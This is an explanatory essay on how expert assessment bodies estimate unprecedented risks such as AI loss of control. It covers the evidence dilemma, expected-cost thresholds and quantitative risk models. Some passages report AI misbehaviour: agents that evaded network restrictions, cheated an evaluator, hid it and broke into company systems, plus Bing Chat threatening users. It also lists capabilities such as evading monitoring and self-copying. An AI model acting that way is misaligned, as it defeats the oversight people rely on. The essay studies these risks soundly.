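# Assessing Risks That Have No Observational Record: Methods for Scientific Assessment Bodies

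## What an assessment body does, and what it lacks when the harm has never happened

An assessment body is a panel of experts whom governments or an international organisation appoint to summarise for decision-makers what researchers know about a question. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors read and weigh what others have published, without doing new research for the assessment, and write a common text under their own names.

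The evidence such authors read usually includes an observational record of past occurrences of the harm, numerous enough to estimate how often it happens and how bad it is. For some harms no such record exists. Nobody has yet seen people permanently lose control of an AI system. In 1974, when two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans could deplete the ozone layer, nobody had measured any loss from that cause. Governments still ask scientists to assess such risks because, for some harms, the first recorded occurrence would come too late to be of much use.

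Every assessment body needs a mandate, authors, reviewers and a way to settle the final text. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, set the usual pattern. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A government that has approved a summary finds it awkward to disown the contents later. But the process is slow for a subject like AI, since an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES cycle about three.

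### Two bodies that assess AI

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the first international assessment of AI risk. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and focuses on risks that arise from their most advanced capabilities. More than 100 experts contributed, and a team of over 30 wrote the text, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The corporate reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the report discusses.

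None of these reviewers has a veto. The UK government published the procedures for the first edition in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these, the chair seeks consensus among the advisers but has the last word on scope and wording, and an adviser who still disagrees may have the dissent noted. The writers make no policy recommendations.

The United Nations has its own panel. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest. They mainly produce one annual report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter thematic briefs when they think it necessary.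 More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which voted against, objected that the panel overreached the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. At the same meeting the British delegate asked the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. The request was reasonable given Oweke's account that governments had failed to agree on detailed operating principles and had settled for a vague resolution.

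The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and had published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) by July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The members affirm that they broadly agree with the contents, and no government or UN office approves the findings.

Both AI bodies have given up the IPCC's line-by-line government approval and gained speed and independence. The UN panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, so its members leave out military AI and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. Their silence on those subjects doesn't mean they think them safe. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members hold their main job at large American technology companies. The two bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers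 to the report and members of the panel, and the panel cites the report as a source. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent bodies would be.

### What a record makes possible

Road deaths are about as well recorded as any harm. Police and hospitals have counted them for decades, and the counts have several uses.

The simplest thing a record provides is a frequency. Suppose a country has 1,600 road deaths a year. If the deaths are roughly independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 40, the square root of 1,600. Next year's total will therefore probably fall within two standard deviations, between 1,520 and 1,680, unless something changes. The records also show how severity varies. Most fatal crashes kill one person, some kill several, and occasionally a coach accident kills dozens, but no single crash dominates the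 total. Finally, assessors can use the records to test precautions. If deaths fall by 300 in the year after a seat-belt law, while a neighbouring country without the law sees no change, chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

Human extinction offers none of this. The count is zero, and nobody would survive to record any other number. There is no range of severities to estimate, because extinction has only one. The most serious loss is the ability to test precautions. Suppose some catastrophe has a 1% probability each year, and a safeguard would cut that to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without the catastrophe is 90.4% without the safeguard and 95.1% with it. Ten such years are likely either way, so a regulator learns almost nothing from them about whether the safeguard works. It would take about 600 years without the catastrophe before the evidence favoured the safeguard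 by odds of 20 to 1.

### Three ways for a record to be missing

When a harm has never happened, the years without it still provide limited evidence about its probability. If the harm has the same probability *p* in every year, independently of other years, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a reasonable upper limit on *p*, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for something like 300,000 years, so natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes probably carry an extinction risk below about 1 in 100,000 a year. This limit may be too low, because nobody would be here to report it if humans had gone extinct. For a technology three years old, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 63% a year.

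The calculation also assumes that *p* is constant. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, a year without disaster is evidence about last year's systems, which were less capable than the current ones.

In other cases there are a few precursor events, which are real incidents that contain some but not all of the steps leading to the harm. The UN panel's thematic brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes one involving AI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging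 Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control (a goal at odds with what people intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it) and that all three had now come together in a real system.

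The panel nevertheless gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and that restraint seems right. The incident shows that the early steps do happen outside purpose-built experiments, but one case gives little basis for estimating how often the later steps would follow. Only months before, Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The incident does not refute that judgment, since people did stop the agents. But their evidence ended in December 2025, and the incident shows how quickly an assessment in this field can become outdated. The UN panel can respond faster through its briefs, although Oweke notes that these get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

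Other harms have a history, but one too sparse or too unlike the present to extrapolate from. Only a handful of influenza pandemics have occurred since 1900, and any estimate of their average death toll depends mostly on whether the period includes 1918. Automation has a long history, but it may no longer be relevant. Bengio and colleagues recount that earlier waves of automation caused hardship for displaced workers, followed in the longer term by strong wage gains for many. Some economists expect AI to have much the same effect, while others argue that an AI able to outperform people at nearly every task would push down wages and employment. More data on past automation will not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether AI is similar enough to past automation for the comparison to hold.

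### Two senses of probability

With road deaths nobody has to ask what "probability" means. Without a record the question becomes unavoidable, because the word has two senses.

A probability can mean a frequency, which is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar cases. It can also mean a degree of belief, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how confident a person is in a claim, given what they know. Someone whose degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 0.2 should consider odds of four to one against rain fair. Where a long record exists, sensible people use the frequency as their degree of belief, so the two senses give the same number.

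A "5% chance that humans lose control of AI by 2050" can only be a degree of belief, because there is no long run of similar worlds in which to count how often this happens. Two experts can read the same literature and arrive at 1% and 20% without either having miscounted. People are reasonably bothered by this, but the numbers are not arbitrary. Degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, so nobody may rate a whole chain of events as more likely than any single event in it. Assessors can also check an expert's record on questions whose answers are now known, even though the 2050 forecast cannot yet be tested.

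Sometimes even a degree of belief is hard to defend. Decision analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model connects causes to outcomes, what probabilities to give the main quantities in it, or how to value the results. The roll of a die is uncertain, but not deeply so, because everyone accepts the same model of it. Loss of control is much closer to deep uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report a lack of detailed threat modelling and of estimates of uncertainty about future capabilities, and they conclude that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether and how today's capabilities would scale into a loss of control. An expert may still estimate the probability at 5%, but that estimate depends on a model that the next expert may reject, and averaging their estimates would not help a minister determine which model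 is right.

Critics often call this whole line of work speculative, which is fair if they mean that nobody has observed the harm. The word should mean no more than that here, because a claim about an unobserved harm can still have a sound basis. An engineer, for example, can calculate that a bridge will fail under a load it has never carried. For risks from future AI, Bengio and colleagues say, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Any of these can be done badly, and the critics are right that a bad theory survives longer when no events contradict it. The remedy is to challenge weak experiments and doubtful premises, since the fact that a harm has never happened is not an objection to either.

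### The order of the work

The people who commission an assessment face what both AI bodies call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is clear and waiting until it may be too late. What they need from the assessor depends partly on which mistake would be worse for them.

The assessor starts by defining the harm. If experts are asked for a number without being told whether "loss of control" includes an escape that engineers shut down the same afternoon, each will answer a slightly different question. Next, the assessor builds a risk model, which breaks the harm into the steps that must occur and gives a probability or quantity for each. Some steps will have good evidence even though the harm as a whole has none, and the assessor looks for it in precursor events, experiments and comparable cases. Where that evidence runs out, experts have to supply judgements,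 preferably through a fixed procedure, and someone has to assess how far to trust them. If the resulting numbers are too unreliable to use, the assessor can describe a range of distinct futures without claiming to know how likely each one is. Finally, the written report has to explain where its authors disagree, and why, for readers who did not take part in the discussions.

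## The evidence dilemma: acting early or waiting for proof

The term "evidence dilemma" dates only from January 2025, but changes in its wording have already affected whether acting too early or waiting too long looks like the worse mistake.

### How the wording changed

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, left policymakers to judge how cautious to be about risks that "remain ambiguous". In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), produced by 96 experts chaired by Bengio, called this problem the evidence dilemma. It warned that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities leapt ahead. Between the end of writing on 5 December 2024 and the report's publication, OpenAI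 shared results for a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front to warn readers that AI had advanced since the report was written.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed both sides of the dilemma. In 2025 they had described the risk of acting early mostly as wasted effort, but they now describe lasting damage. They write that early action may be "even harmful", and the executive summary adds the danger of "entrenching ineffective interventions". They also warn that waiting "could leave society vulnerable", though the main statements of the dilemma no longer mention mitigation becoming impossible.

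In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put more weight on the danger of waiting. The panel writes that policymakers need evidence to decide, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". It concedes that a decision taken now would lack scientific grounding, but its account of the dilemma does not mention that such a decision might do harm. The web page for its *Preliminary Report* uses the milder term "evidence challenge". The panel lists more realistic tests, methods for examining what goes on inside a model, and tracking of systems after release as remedies, and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". That seems right, and it makes "dilemma" slightly too strong a word, since ministers face a trade-off that they can make less severe.

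### Why the evidence comes late

Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers do not share. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do or explain why it gave a particular answer, and tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a regulator who looked only at the scores would have missed the problem.

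AI developers know a good deal that regulators don't, including what data they used to train a model and what safety problems came up during development. They have legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret, such as security and intellectual property. But outsiders cannot easily get this information themselves, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build and the public often cannot use the developers' best systems.

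Market failures and slow institutions make the dilemma worse, and they persist even after the evidence is clear. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the benefit of preventing harm goes to other people. Major laws take years to pass, during which leading systems improve from month to month. Any plan to wait for proof should therefore allow for the additional time it takes to pass a law.

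### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it as a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads, a harm that people could already see.

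The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's dilemma in three ways. Collingridge's early regulators do not know what to look for, whereas people who worry about AI have described the harms at length and disagree about whether they will happen. Collingridge also expected trouble to build up gradually as society came to rely on a technology, while Bengio's 2025 wording allows for a sudden leap that leaves no time to respond. Finally, Collingridge feared that the technology would become entrenched, and the 2026 edition adds the concern that the rules will become entrenched too.

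The early internet is a good example of Collingridge's dilemma, except that regulators had more evidence than the dilemma supposes and still did not act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recounts that the internet's designers wrote the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers had pointed out security weaknesses years before 1988, when a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix once businesses had built on the network.

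Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that they can discover to be mistaken and then easily reverse. This applies to regulations as much as to machines, and a simple calculation shows how much following the advice helps.

### How likely must a harm be before acting pays?

Suppose a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss of 100 units, while a precaution against it would cause a loss of 5. The precaution removes 80% of the harm if ministers take it now, but only 20% if they wait until the harm appears.

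Acting now costs 5 for certain, plus the remaining 20 if the harm comes, so the expected cost is 5 + 20*p*, where *p* is the probability of the harm. Waiting costs nothing if the harm never comes. If it does come, ministers pay the 5 at that point and society still suffers 80, so the expected cost is 85*p*. Acting now is therefore cheaper when *p* exceeds 5/65, or about 7.7%. At a probability of 5%, the expected cost is 6 for acting and 4.25 for waiting. At 10%, it is 7 for acting and 8.5 for waiting.

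So it can make sense to act against a harm that will probably never happen. If ministers faced many separate harms like this one, each with a 10% probability, about nine in ten of their precautions would turn out to be "unnecessary" in the sense of the 2025 report, but they would still have been right to take them. This reasoning does not extend to precautions that are ineffective or that nobody can repeal.

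| Change to the example | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Acting is cheaper when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 20*p* | 85*p* | 7.7% |
| Early action removes only 50% | 5 + 50*p* | 85*p* | 14.3% |
| Early action removes only 30% | 5 + 70*p* | 85*p* | 33.3% |
| The rule is permanent, and costs a further 10 if the harm never comes | 15 + 10*p* | 85*p* | 20% |
| Early action removes only 50%, and the rule is permanent | 15 + 40*p* | 85*p* | 33.3% |
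| Late action is impossible | 5 + 20*p* | 100*p* | 6.3% |
| Late action removes 70% | 5 + 20*p* | 35*p* | 33.3% |
| The harm costs 1,000 | 5 + 200*p* | 805*p* | 0.8% |

If early action is no more effective than late action, the threshold reaches 100% and there is no reason to act early. Making the rule permanent raises the threshold from 7.7% to 20%, and the difference measures the value of Collingridge's advice. The 2025 concern that late mitigation might become impossible barely changes the threshold, because late action achieves so little anyway. The threshold depends far more on whether a warning would arrive in time for late action to work.

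In the last row, where the harm is ten times as large, the threshold falls below 1%, and it is doubtful that probabilities obtained from experts are precise enough for that calculation. The other inputs are also uncertain. The UN panel counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness, so the 80% in the example is as much of a guess as *p*. The calculation also ignores who bears the cost and who bears the harm. A company bears most of the cost of the precaution and the public bears most of the harm, so they may disagree about whether to act even if they agree on every number.

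### The case against demanding proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because nothing happens until somebody meets it. The argument is aimed at a broad group of people. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado opposed any new kind of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further and argued that estimating the probability of risk from human-level AI is meaningless, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate.

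The strongest point in Casper and colleagues' reply is that the existing evidence is biased in a predictable direction. Researchers find what is easy to measure. For example, a language model's openly hostile statements about a group are easy to spot and train away, while subtler associations survive. Companies also choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

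An unprecedented failure does not appear in the record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. Those flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because nine flights without a failure cannot exclude a failure rate of 28% per flight. This figure comes from the same formula that puts an upper limit on the yearly probability of a harm that has not yet happened.

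Casper and colleagues also say that industry distorts the evidence, as tobacco and oil companies once did. They print old quotations about smoking and climate change beside a recent one about AI and ask the reader to guess which is which. This argument is weaker, because the tobacco companies were denying evidence that existed. Bommasani and colleagues recount that studies had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s and that the US Surgeon General formally did so in 1964. Much of the evidence on loss of control does not exist yet, and someone who points this out may simply be correct. The historical cases were also chosen because the danger was real, so they can't be used to estimate how often a call for more research has prevented a pointless rule.

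Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 possible US regulations and official requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material in their comments. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how industry captures regulators. Industry could still do so through lobbying and research funding, which they did not measure. The finding that businesses cite less evidence also fits Casper and colleagues' other complaint, that companies keep what they know to themselves.

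### Rules that outlive their evidence

Those who favor waiting for proof worry that rules written on weak evidence will stay in force after the evidence has changed. In AI, for example, some regulators decided which models a rule should cover by the amount of computing power used in training. Developers have since made large gains by letting models compute for longer when they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. As a result, such a rule can fail to cover dangerous new models and still apply to older, harmless ones.

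Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor proxy for risk. They respond by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. They grant that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing information and mistakes in them do little harm. For example, a company wrongly covered by a registration threshold only has to fill in some forms.

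This argument is persuasive about rules that cover too much, but less so about rules that cover too little, because a regulator with an official register may stop looking for what isn't on it.

Early rules can also be too weak, as the tobacco case shows. The first US regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for that warning instead of something stronger, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher efforts by the states. An industry that gains from delay can also gain from an early rule if it chooses the rule. Setting a date by which a law must be reviewed or lapse would help against both kinds of mistake. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend that officials be able to replace the measure a threshold uses, as well as adjust the number.

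### Paying for better evidence

Ministers can also pay for monitoring. Suppose, in the earlier example, that monitoring costs 1 and gives enough warning for a later precaution to remove 60% of the harm instead of 20%. The expected cost is then 1 + 45*p*, which is lower than the cost of either waiting or acting now when *p* is between 2.5% and 16%. At 10%, monitoring costs 5.5, compared with 7 for acting now and 8.5 for waiting. But if ministers receive the warning and respond no sooner than they would have without it, the expected cost is 1 + 85*p*, which is 1 more than waiting without monitoring.

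Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the California report at Newsom's request after the veto, favour this course. They want developers to publish more about their safety practices and test results. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harms after release. They accept many kinds of evidence, including simulations and historical comparisons, arguing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They warn that the opportunity to set up good governance may not last.

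Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, many of which overlap with those already discussed. Their list also includes registration of the most advanced models and independent risk assessments. To the objection that these measures would burden developers, they respond that the largest developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding ones. Another objection is that reporting duties lead to stricter laws later. They reply that if this happens, it will be because lawmakers found the information persuasive, and that evidence is meant to inform such decisions.

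The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rishi Bommasani was the first author of a 2024 article that Stephen Casper and colleagues single out for criticism, partly because it asked that risks meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". But a duty to report incidents is hardly a highly committal policy. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor have all served in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*. The remaining disagreement is mostly about marginal risk. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to centre their reasoning on it. Casper and colleagues point out that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative, so insisting on a firm one would reintroduce the high evidentiary standard.

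One way to ensure that better evidence leads to action is to agree on the response in advance. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises stronger safeguards if tests show, for example, that a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. People who disagree about *p* can still agree on what to do if the test comes out badly. Some companies have also acted before the evidence was clear. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. That places the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe, the reverse of what most people calling for evidence-based policy intend. But if-then commitments are largely voluntary, companies set their own thresholds, and a study of earlier promises found that companies had kept them unevenly.

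Governments have started to require some of this by law. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the European Union has rules on testing and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to say what difference such laws make. According to the UN panel, the companies under evaluation still design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share, which could limit what the laws achieve.

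## Defining the harm and breaking it into steps

Ministers deciding whether to act early or wait need *p*, the probability of the harm, and experts can estimate it only once the harm is defined. The question "Is AI an existential risk?" does not define it. Some people take "existential" to mean human extinction, while others include a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over it. "Is" might mean "could conceivably be" or "probably will be". The question also gives no date and does not specify what governments do in the meantime. If one expert answers 2% and another 20%, the difference may come only from how they read the question.

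### Writing a question that has an answer

To make the question usable, the assessor has to specify the outcome, the threshold at which it counts as having happened, the time horizon, and the policies experts should assume.

Even assessors who work together define the outcome differently. Bengio and colleagues limit their discussion of loss of control to cases where AI systems actively undermine human control. They set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes both, although Bengio also sat on its steering committee. Experts using the broader definition should give a higher probability, because it includes everything in the narrower one.

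The threshold is harder to define. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", and people can disagree at length about what counts as "extremely costly". Setting the threshold by the AI's capabilities is no easier, because *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which capabilities would be enough, or at what level. It is safer to set the threshold in deaths, money or days. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) does this for one step of its argument, using a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage.

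Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, while some models of AI-assisted cyberattacks cover only one year, so their probabilities are not directly comparable. A 10% probability over 25 years is about 0.4% a year if the risk is constant. The risk from AI almost certainly changes over time, so it helps to ask about several dates.

People most often forget the policies. Two experts with identical beliefs about AI will give different answers if one assumes that governments will respond in time and the other assumes that they won't. A usable version of the original question might be:

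> If the laws and company safeguards in force on 1 January 2027 stay in place, what is the probability that, before 1 January 2051, one or more AI systems will operate outside anyone's control for at least 30 days while a national government tries to stop them, and cause at least one million deaths by doing so?

The assessor can then ask the question again, replacing the last clause with one that specifies a stricter law. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of the stricter law's effect, which a minister needs as much as *p* itself.

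Decision analysts test such wording by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the whole future but has no opinions. If the clairvoyant could answer yes or no without asking what any of the words mean, the question is ready. This question comes close, but it is much narrower than the original. It leaves out passive loss of control, which needs its own question, and its threshold of a million deaths is far below extinction. The assessor can repeat the question with thresholds of 10,000 deaths, a million deaths, and human extinction. The probability cannot rise as the threshold rises, so an expert whose estimates increase with the threshold has misunderstood something.

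### Three conditions for losing control

Even a well-written question is hard to answer all at once. Experts can use a risk model to consider the harm one step at a time.

Bengio and colleagues break loss of control into three conditions, without attaching numbers to them. The AI system must have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The relevant capabilities include planning, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, getting around monitoring, and copying itself to other computers.

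A harmful propensity can arise when a person instructs the system to escape control, or when training goes wrong. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal.

An AI's opportunities to cause harm depend on its environment, specifically how critical the systems around it are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities than an agent that can rent computers and move money.

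This model is useful mainly for locating disagreements. One sceptic may think AI will never be capable enough, while another thinks it will be but that monitoring will catch it. Both think the risk is low, but different evidence would change their minds. The model also lets an assessor say exactly how an incident falls short of the harm. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, all three conditions were present, but not strongly enough to prevent people from stopping the agents.

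The model does not specify how much of each condition is enough. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities may combine in poorly understood ways, so even an agreed threshold for each one might not show when the combination becomes dangerous.

### Putting numbers on the steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, so checking a design requires a numerical estimate of how often such failures would occur. AI companies instead mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which are only the source of the risk.

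The method begins by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, the team's lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the team keeps a few that are realistic, fairly common, and likely to change with AI.

They then break each scenario into four parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The product of the four is the expected damage per year. The probability of success is the most complicated, so they split it into the steps of an attack. If an attacker needs every step, they multiply the probabilities of the steps. If any one of several methods is enough and the attacker can try them all, the probability of success is 1 minus the probability that every method fails. For example, two independent methods that each work 30% of the time give a 51% chance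 of success (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

How finely to split a harm into steps is a matter of judgement. Small steps are easier to estimate, and they show where a safeguard would do most good. But if experts estimate only five particular ways that criminals could get into a network, they will leave out any others, whereas a single estimate of whether criminals will get in can draw on everything the experts know about break-ins. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a step whole when good data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

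Next they estimate each parameter for a world without useful AI, mostly from historical data. Experts then use a structured elicitation procedure to estimate it again, assuming attackers have an AI that can solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give ranges as well as best guesses.

The last task is to calculate how uncertain the total is, given the uncertainty in each parameter. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each parameter from the experts' ranges, combines the values into a total, and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of these totals is the measure of uncertainty.

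### A ransomware model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models. One covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into medium-sized companies, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. These are the estimates without AI:

| Parameter | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
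|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over all victims, including those who pay nothing | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The probability of success is 6.4%, the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack. The later steps include spreading through the network (65%), collecting the data (90%), and encrypting the files (80%). Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

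Murray and colleagues note that this is a simple multiplication, without the simulation. Using averages instead of the most likely values makes a large difference, because the ranges stretch much further up than down and the averages are therefore higher. They calculate the average of such a range as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. With the table's low and high values as the limits, the average number of groups is 13.5. Treating the attempts and costs in the same way raises the expected damage to about $180 million, although the underlying estimates are unchanged.

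The team also compared the model with real-world measurements. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as these groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The model fits less well on attacks per criminal. It implies that about 100 criminals carry out 128 successful attacks a year, or 1.3 each, whereas the team estimated three or four each from past cases.

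Adding the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and decreased it in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect that the decreases are partly an artefact. They had human estimates of AI's effect for only the model in the table, and used language models playing security experts for the rest. These simulated experts sometimes gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original ranges, which lowered the averages. Where the team could compare the two groups, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

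Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The AI systems in the study are also old. Casper and Mindermann reported in July 2026 that new AI models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The risk models are more useful for showing which parameter matters and for making testable predictions. One prediction is that ransomware attacks per group will rise noticeably once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, a test that uses real software flaws.

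However, the method depends on ransomware's record of past attacks. For an attack that has never happened, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are a different problem. They believe their method can be extended to loss of control, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

### What six multiplications do

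Six steps with a probability of 0.3 each have a combined probability of about 0.07%. At 0.5 each the combined probability is 1.6%, and at 0.7 it is 12%. On a hard question, estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 are not very different, but over six steps they lead to results that differ by a factor of about 160.

Carlsmith's argument happens to have six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have occurred:

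1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its strategic situation and outperforms people at tasks that bring power (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than flawed ones that people still want to use (40%).
4. Some of the flawed systems will seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
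5. This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to every step, with the last capped at 100%, raises it to 13%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.6%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%, which requires only a modest change in the probability of each step. The steps are more informative than the total because readers can dispute each one separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes this easier by dividing the argument into separate claims, such as the claim that AI systems will know that they are in training.

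Reviewers are quite good at spotting a single bad number. Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, made up reasons for the new values, and sent the model to a security expert, who objected to all three. This test involved only one expert, however, and a model whose numbers are all reasonable can still give the wrong total.

### Routes that the model omits

A chain of steps describes one way for the harm to happen. Suppose the modelled route has a probability of 1.6% and three unmodelled routes have a probability of 1% each. If the four routes are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 4.5%, nearly three times the published figure.

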